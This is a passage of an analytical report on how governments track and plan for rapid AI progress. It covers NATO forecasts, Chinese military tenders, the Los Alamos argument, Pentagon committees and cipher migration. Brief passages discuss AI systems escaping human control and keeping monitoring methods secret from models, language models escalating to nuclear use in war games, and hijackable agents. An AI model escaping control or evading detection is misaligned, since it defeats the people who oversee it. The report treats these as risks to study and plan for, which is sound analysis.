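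AMIAD and Mistral also do research together. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics, automation, embedded systems (computers built into equipment) and models that handle several kinds of data. Militaries clearly need models small enough to run inside a vehicle without a network connection, and companies selling cloud services have less reason to build them.

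Mistral overstates the partnership's effect when it presents it as a guarantee of France's "technological independence", because an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips used to train large models. The partnership also replaces France's dependence on several foreign suppliers with dependence on one French supplier. If Mistral falls behind, AMIAD, which is also its research partner, will have to choose between an older national model and a better foreign one.

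Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mistral is already behind on military tasks. AISI's figure of four to seven months covers two Chinese models, not Mistral's. AMIAD doesn't appear to publish its own evaluations, or to say how often it compares Mistral with American models. The agreement shows that French units may use the models, but not how many do or how well the models work.

### NATO's twenty-year forecasts

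NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) coordinates research among the members' defence laboratories and publishes a 20-year technology forecast. It has replaced its *Tech Trends Report 2017* with new editions in 2020, 2023 and 2025. This schedule is slow for AI, because even at the slower rate that AISI estimated in November 2025, the hacking tasks that models can complete become eight times as long in two years, the gap between the last two editions.

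When NATO launched the 2020 edition of the forecasts, its deputy secretary general said it would "guide research at NATO and our Allies", according to NATO. The science strategy that the alliance adopted in June 2025 takes account of the latest edition.

For the 2020 edition, STO drew on a network of about 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. Staff combined published forecasts, workshops, national research programmes and "Technology Watch Cards", which the organisation's experts use to track individual technologies. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) notes that the cards were current as of February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. The information on them was more than a year old when the edition appeared in March 2020.

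Reding and Eaton saw "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau" and noted other writers' fears of an "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment. They thought human-level AI was unlikely within 20 years and might be impossible. OpenAI published GPT-3 two months later, and the plateau did not occur. The 20-year period in their forecast about human-level AI ends in 14 years.

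They predicted the uses of AI much better. They expected convincing fake video and audio, attacks that corrupt training data, and software agents that look for security flaws. They also expected AI to speed up science and help develop better AI, and they recognised that industry was behind most new applications. Like DARPA's officials three years later, they were better at predicting what companies would do than how fast companies would do it.

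The next edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023), added a survey of STO's experts and a computer model called STEAM, which analyses millions of scientific articles and abstracts. The report describes STEAM's results as "more indicative than definitive". STEAM analysed only English text, and its builders still planned to add patents and other languages. IARPA's FUSE programme had covered patents and Chinese-language text in the previous decade.

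Both editions rate each technology's readiness from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operations) and give a date by which it should mature.

| Area of AI | 2020 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms (2020), advanced AI (2023) | Level 4, by 2030 | Level 3–4, 2035 or later |
| Applications | Level 6, by 2030 | Level 5–6, 2025–2030 |
| People and AI working as a team | Level 4, by 2035 | Level 3–4, 2035 or later |

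The edition published in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4, thus moved the expected date for advanced AI back by at least five years. The change of name may explain part of this, since the new name seems to refer to more general systems. But the edition, which was illustrated using an AI image generator, also focused on the wrong methods. Its list of key methods includes linear regression and decision trees, and mentions transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, only at the end of a bracket about an older kind of network.

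The latest edition, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, would be harder to grade. It groups AI and quantum technology in one of six broad trends, each with a rough timeline and an impact score. It says artificial general intelligence would be revolutionary "if" someone develops it, but doesn't estimate when. The report is clearer about dependence on private companies, warning that they now drive even defence innovation and might use coercion to keep their customers.

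*Science and Technology Macro Trends* thanks about twenty outside bodies and NATO offices, including Dstl, the Swedish and Norwegian defence laboratories and the Italian arms maker Leonardo. None is a frontier AI company. STO's experts may have contacts at such companies, but the listed sources are mostly surveys, workshops, national strategies and think tank reports, which all lag behind the companies' own work.

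*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* accuses the organisation of "methodological opacity" and of treating technology as if it developed by its own logic. The first complaint is fair, since the 2023 edition had a chapter and two appendices on methods, whereas the 2025 edition has a short list. NATO leaders also get a classified second volume, which might explain the methods further.

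NATO mostly forecasts technologies other than AI, and updating a forecast every two or three years is reasonable for hypersonic missiles or new materials. Military planners also need some view of the 2040s. According to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends*, scientists at a conference described their job as giving a best estimate of when each capability will mature. NATO could keep the long forecast and update the AI chapter every few months, perhaps using AISI's results. Guarguaglini's *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* reports that STO and NATO's communications agency have at least started a separate scan of AI's military implications.

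NATO has done less about access to models. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 called it "vital" to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable, but Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that the strategy didn't explain how. Each member mostly buys for its own forces. If one army relies on Mistral and another on ChatGPT, they may have trouble working together. The 2025 paper predicts that this problem will grow as members adopt technology at different speeds.

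### What Chinese tenders show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests for bids, which are the best open evidence of what they want from AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). They found requests for software that would help commanders to plan strategy from public data and to choose targets.

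Those requests end just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents, over six months of 2025, for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) reports that CSET researchers have also seen requests to deploy models from Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek.

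A military unit can run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own network, so a dispute with the developer, like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, would be less of a threat. But the PLA would also get the models' faults. For example, agents built on the updated R1 would be as easy to hijack as the ones CAISI tested, unless the PLA retrained the model.

A tender shows that an office wanted something, but not that a contractor delivered it, that it worked or that anyone uses it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* goes further and describes the PLA as already "testing" AI for unmanned vehicles and target acquisition. CSET's phrase, "wish list", fits the documents better. The notices are also a biased sample, because the most secret projects presumably never appear on a public website.

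Contract awards are slightly stronger evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations, and analyses the 338 that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were firms that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, about three each. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence.

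The PLA gets AI from many young firms as well as from its traditional suppliers. This is less orderly than the picture in NATO's 2025 edition, which claims that nearly all Chinese research serves specific national security goals. Many of the newer firms advertise technology for both civilian and military customers, much as American start-ups do.

China depends on other countries mainly for chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory notes that many of the models the PLA asks for, including DeepSeek's, were trained on chips designed in the United States. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred tenders and saw a shift towards Chinese chips. In an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found that organisations tied to the PLA wanted Huawei's chips, but it could not confirm the shift or verify every tender. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did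 not answer Reuters' questions, according to the version of the investigation in BusinessWorld.

CSET concludes that looser American export controls would help the PLA. That follows if chips are the constraint on Chinese developers, but the tenders alone can't show how much difference better chips would make to a working military system.

Outsiders know least about how Chinese military researchers follow American AI. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. Anyone who adapts a model learns a good deal about it, so this work is probably one way Chinese researchers keep track. They also write about AI and warfare in journals, and a CSET researcher has reviewed dozens of these articles. And they can read what American companies, CAISI and DARPA publish. But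 there is no known Chinese military counterpart to AISI that publishes its tests. There is also no good public evidence of how often the PLA updates its view of American models or whether that view affects what it funds.

### The five compared

Britain publishes tests the most often of the four, although it owns none of the leading models. NATO can call on thousands of experts but revises its forecasts the least often. In the table, "unclear" means that there is too little public information to judge, not that a body is doing nothing.

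| | Who watches | How often findings are revised | Models for military use | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, the NSA and DARPA's own staff | Around major releases, with many results secret | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | A few American companies |
| Britain | AISI, working with Dstl | Around major releases | Unclear | American companies' voluntary cooperation |
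| France | AMIAD | Unclear | Mistral's | One French company, and American-designed chips |
| NATO | STO and its network of national experts | Every two to three years | Unclear, and members mostly choose their own | Members' suppliers |
| China | Unclear | Unclear | Tenders name DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, but actual use is unclear | American-designed chips, to an uncertain degree |

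## What the pace of AI means for national security planning

Even an agency that revised its view of AI every month would have to fit what it learned into plans that last for years. In December 2026 the Pentagon is finishing its budget request for fiscal 2028, money it can start spending in October 2027. The armed services began preparing that request early in 2026, before any model had completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company. The Pentagon's spending plans cover the next five years, and its weapons last much longer. Shipyards began building the first Columbia-class nuclear-missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. The Navy expects to use the class until late in the century.

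Defence plans need to cover many years because nobody can design a submarine in six months, and crews need doctrine that stays the same long enough for them to learn it. Planners therefore estimate what technology an enemy will have during a weapon's life and design for that. If an important capability appears within months, the estimate can be wrong before the weapon is finished. The government also can't set the pace of AI development. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz describe the government as a customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

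### The Los Alamos argument

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States can't stay secure on its present course. They write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In their account, defence planning depends on the country developing its defences at roughly the pace of science, which determines what an adversary could build. They expect AI to speed up science so much that the two paces no longer match.

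To show how wrong a forecast can be, they imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who extends the trends of the time:

- **Protein structures.** Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, science would have matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** An AI model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional methods. Computers that double in speed every 18 months would need about 23 years to gain as much.
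- **New materials.** Researchers were finding about 2,500 stable structures a year, so the nearly 400,000 that AI proposed would have taken 160 years.

The authors also list four assumptions about research that they think AI has overturned or soon will: that a complex advance needs many kinds of expert working together, that work at the frontier needs the best people in the field, that writing a paper takes longer than reading it, and that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem almost always costs too much.

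The assumption about cost is probably the most important, and the paper illustrates it with code-breaking. Six mathematicians paid $20,000 a month each cost $1.44 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers in that time. The paper suggests that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each idea would cost 30 cents, almost five million times less. It would then make sense for a country to use the agents even if each of their ideas was a million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea.

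Nuclear deterrence could fail in several ways as a result. An enemy might find a way to stop the United States from striking back, or launch an attack that nobody could trace. A crisis might escalate too fast for leaders to control. An AI system that has escaped human control might not be deterred by threats of retaliation.

Their main remedy is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would search for new weapons and for weaknesses in American ones. No theory predicts what 100,000 agents would discover, so they think the only way to find out is to try. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies, and a wide variety of ways to strike back, so that no single breakthrough could disable them all. They propose preparing for rogue AI with an isolated computer for studying it, response teams set up in advance, and more secrecy about detection methods,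 which AI models currently learn about from public text.

### Where the argument is weak

The three examples of faster science are less impressive than they look. The materials were computer predictions, and the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined them in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The weather model learned from decades of records that conventional simulation helped produce. AlphaFold is the strongest example because its predictions nearly match laboratory measurements.

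The cost calculation only works when answers are easy to check, as with a factorisation, which anyone can check by multiplying the factors. The paper puts new ways to identify undersea vehicles in the same class, but a navy would surely want to test those at sea. A thousand ideas from one model may also share the same blind spot, so they are worth less than a thousand independent attempts.

A bigger gap in the image of the two clocks is that the adversary has a slow clock too. A country that discovered how to detect submarines would still have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean, which would take years and might be visible. Hackers, however, can use a newly discovered flaw almost at once. The argument is therefore much stronger for software and codes than for ships and missiles.

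Generous and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They reply that a country would keep such a breakthrough secret, which is true, but the public record would look the same if there were none. They offer no evidence for their guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, generating and evaluating tens of thousands of military "breakthroughs" a week. They also admit they have no satisfactory answer to small groups that use AI to build dangerous weapons. Their main proposal may be right, but it would bring a large new facility to laboratories like their own, so someone outside the laboratories should check the case for it.

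### Four other positions

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND recommend planning for several futures at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they list a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in national power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability between countries. They point out that solving one problem can make another worse. For example, a country that races to get a wonder weapon may frighten its rivals into acting rashly. Since nobody knows which problem will come first, a policy that does fairly well against all five may be better than one designed for a single forecast.

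Planning around a list of problems is more practical for small, reversible spending than for large purchases, because the list doesn't tell a budget official what to buy and preparing for everything is expensive. DARPA could fund a study of each of the five problems for less than the price of one ship.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. This form of deterrence has the advantage of not requiring trust or a treaty, because large data centres are already vulnerable.

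Nuclear deterrence relies on signs that everyone can recognise, such as a missile launch. An AI project may give no clear sign that it is about to succeed, and even the US government has trouble learning what American companies have built. A country that feared missing the moment might attack too early. Generous and colleagues see strikes on AI infrastructure as a source of instability. They worry that a lead of several months could give one side a large enough advantage to provoke the other to attack, and they want countries to agree in advance on whether data centres are legitimate targets.

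The Pentagon's position is that the greatest danger is being slow. Hegseth told senators that AI would help the military to "respond faster", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The best argument for moving quickly is that troops who use a new model for a year learn where it helps and where it fails, while a military that waits for perfect assurance gets neither the benefit nor the experience. A rival with more practice could therefore gain an advantage without having better models.

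The argument is weaker for decisions about force, where a mistake may be impossible to correct. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make institutions less willing to evaluate and debate it. They also point out that AI filters the information a commander sees. The options on the screen can steer an officer's decision even when the officer has the final say.

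They want war games to include the effects of AI on escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tried this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), letting five language models run eight fictional countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Those models date from 2023, no military has proposed giving a chatbot that much authority, and people escalate in war games too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made a fairer comparison, giving 214 national security experts and players simulated by language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Even a model as careful as the average officer would create a new risk if hundreds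 of officers consulted it, because its mistakes would be the same everywhere. The Pentagon would also have to repeat such experiments with each new model.

### What the planning bodies have produced

Congress and the White House have created several bodies and deadlines to deal with the pace of AI. Much of this work may be classified, and the table covers only what was public in early December 2026.

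| Task | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | 1 April 2026 | None apparent |
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 | None apparent |
| Plan for computing and an AI test range | 3 September 2026 | None apparent |
| Steering committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Super Intelligence Force's 120 days | About 12 February 2027 | A charter, a first meeting and a report commissioned |
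| Standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |

The U.S. Congress gave the AI Futures Steering Committee the broadest task in its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the head of the CDAO, and the under secretary who oversees DARPA. The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, forecast its progress over several time horizons, assess what adversaries may do with it, and work out how commanders can override AI systems. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report.

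These are the right people, because they can change budgets. They are also extremely busy, and Congress gave the committee no staff or money. It has to meet only once every three months, so Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculate that it may meet three or four times before it reports. They fear that its members will delegate the work to junior staff. Senator Banks took an interest early on. In a March letter about competition with China, he asked for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026). At the end of June there was still no public sign that the committee existed.

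A single report is poorly suited to a subject that changes every few months. The committee continues until the end of 2027 but does not have to report to Congress after January of that year. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to press it for updates during the remaining 11 months. The committee could be more useful by publishing a few dated forecasts, with probabilities, after each meeting. These would be easier to grade than DARPA's 2023 predictions.

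The same act required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models, but the first assessments of its major systems aren't due until January 2028. Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excluded anything used only for research or testing. The definition exempts most of what DARPA would try, and perhaps some very powerful systems with few users.

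### New rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent need. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

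In section 3(a) of NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Michael Horowitz, former head of the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, thinks an update makes sense given the rate of change, but that its value depends on its content. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions.

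An annual review should stop the policy from falling another decade behind, though it could make weapon designers' work harder. A weapon begun in 2027 and ready in 2033 might face six revisions of the policy. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by keeping the basic principles fixed and revising mainly the tests.

Congress may write some of the principles into law itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they chose their targets. The draft would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The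 House version left more to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon can move quickly when its leaders care enough. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. Two months later, a memorandum said the command would begin operating on 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress didn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had. However, the rules for many of the weapons the command will use are three months overdue, unless they have been issued privately.

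### Computing, a test range and a task force

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 comes closest to what the Los Alamos paper recommends. It calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities for the next generation of AI, and to build an AI test range. A government range could add the human defenders that AISI's simulated networks lack, or copy a military network that no company is allowed to see.

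The test range needs money from Congress, so it faces the same slow budget process it is supposed to help with. If the Pentagon first asked for the money in its fiscal 2028 request, construction would be unlikely to start before October 2027. Renting computers from a cloud company would be faster, but the agencies would depend even more on the firms whose models they want to test.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a much shorter timetable. The White House published an executive order and an agreement with AI companies on 29 September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). CBS News reports in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* that Trump announced the force five days later. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who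 oversees DARPA. The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter and held its first official meeting on 15 October. It decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has 120 days for its work, and that companies will probably release two or three notable models in that time. Officials as well as researchers now worry about losing control of AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance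 at 10% or more. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had worked for the Pentagon.

Because its members are so senior, the force could settle disputes between agencies that a Pentagon committee can't. But it has no legal authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That could produce standards faster than Congress would, though the companies would again be helping to write the tests for their own products. It also isn't clear how the force's work fits with the steering committee's report, which is due about two weeks before the 120 days end.

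### When to replace a cipher

The clearest case of AI research upsetting a long-term plan is the replacement of the encryption that protects government secrets. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. In 2022 President Biden set a goal of moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption, as far as feasible, by 2035.

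The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether such a plan is fast enough. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration will take, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old cipher. The last message under the old cipher goes out after y years and has to stay secret for x more, so the cipher must survive for both periods together.

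Suppose a planner in 2026 expects the migration to take nine years and the old cipher to last 14. The table compares this with a break after eight years, and then with a faster migration. The numbers are illustrative.

| Data | Years secret | 9-year migration, break in 14 | 9-year migration, break in 8 | 4-year migration, break in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a troop movement | Almost 0 | Safe | At risk | Safe |
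| Plans for a weapons purchase | 3 | Safe | At risk | Safe |
| Name of a spy | 50 | At risk | At risk | At risk |

If the enemy breaks the cipher six years early, it could read even troop orders for a year before the army stops using the old cipher. A four-year migration would prevent this. It can't protect the names of spies that the enemy has already recorded in encrypted form, but it does reduce how many more the enemy collects.

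Until recently, estimates of z depended mostly on how fast engineers could build quantum computers. In 2026 AI made mathematical advances harder to predict too. In July Anthropic published an attack that its Mythos Preview model had found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Los Alamos researchers had predicted this kind of discovery eight months earlier, but their figure of a few hundred dollars for a thousand ideas did not indicate how much it would cost to find one that worked.

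In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that some equipment may still use. At the end of the month Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points on which the main quantum-resistant standards rely. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in an exponential attack. Lengthening the keys therefore adds less protection.

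The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant ciphers. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

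The more worrying news that same week concerned the ciphers in use today. US officials urged a faster switch away from them because of unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice work. VandeHei's account of AI companies warning the NSA that summer about their progress in code-breaking mathematics probably describes the background.

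None of these bodies appears to have published a new date for when today's ciphers will fail. Planners have learned that the ciphers may fail sooner than they thought, and that whoever discovers the next attack may keep it secret. They can't do much about either, but they can shorten the time needed to replace the ciphers by listing now where each one is used and replacing it first where information must stay secret longest.

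The lattice results mean that the new ciphers could fail too. An agency that spends nine years replacing one fixed cipher with another might have to start again. It would do better to build systems in which staff can change the cipher with a software update, much as DARPA wants to be able to change the models in DICE. It could also encrypt the most valuable data with two unrelated ciphers, so that an enemy has to break both, though this would make its systems slower and more complex.

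This is easy enough for an office computer but much harder for a satellite or a missile with its cipher built into a chip. For such equipment, y could be as long as its remaining life. A Columbia-class submarine that enters service in the early 2030s may have to change its ciphers several times before it retires, so its designers need to make that possible before it goes to sea.
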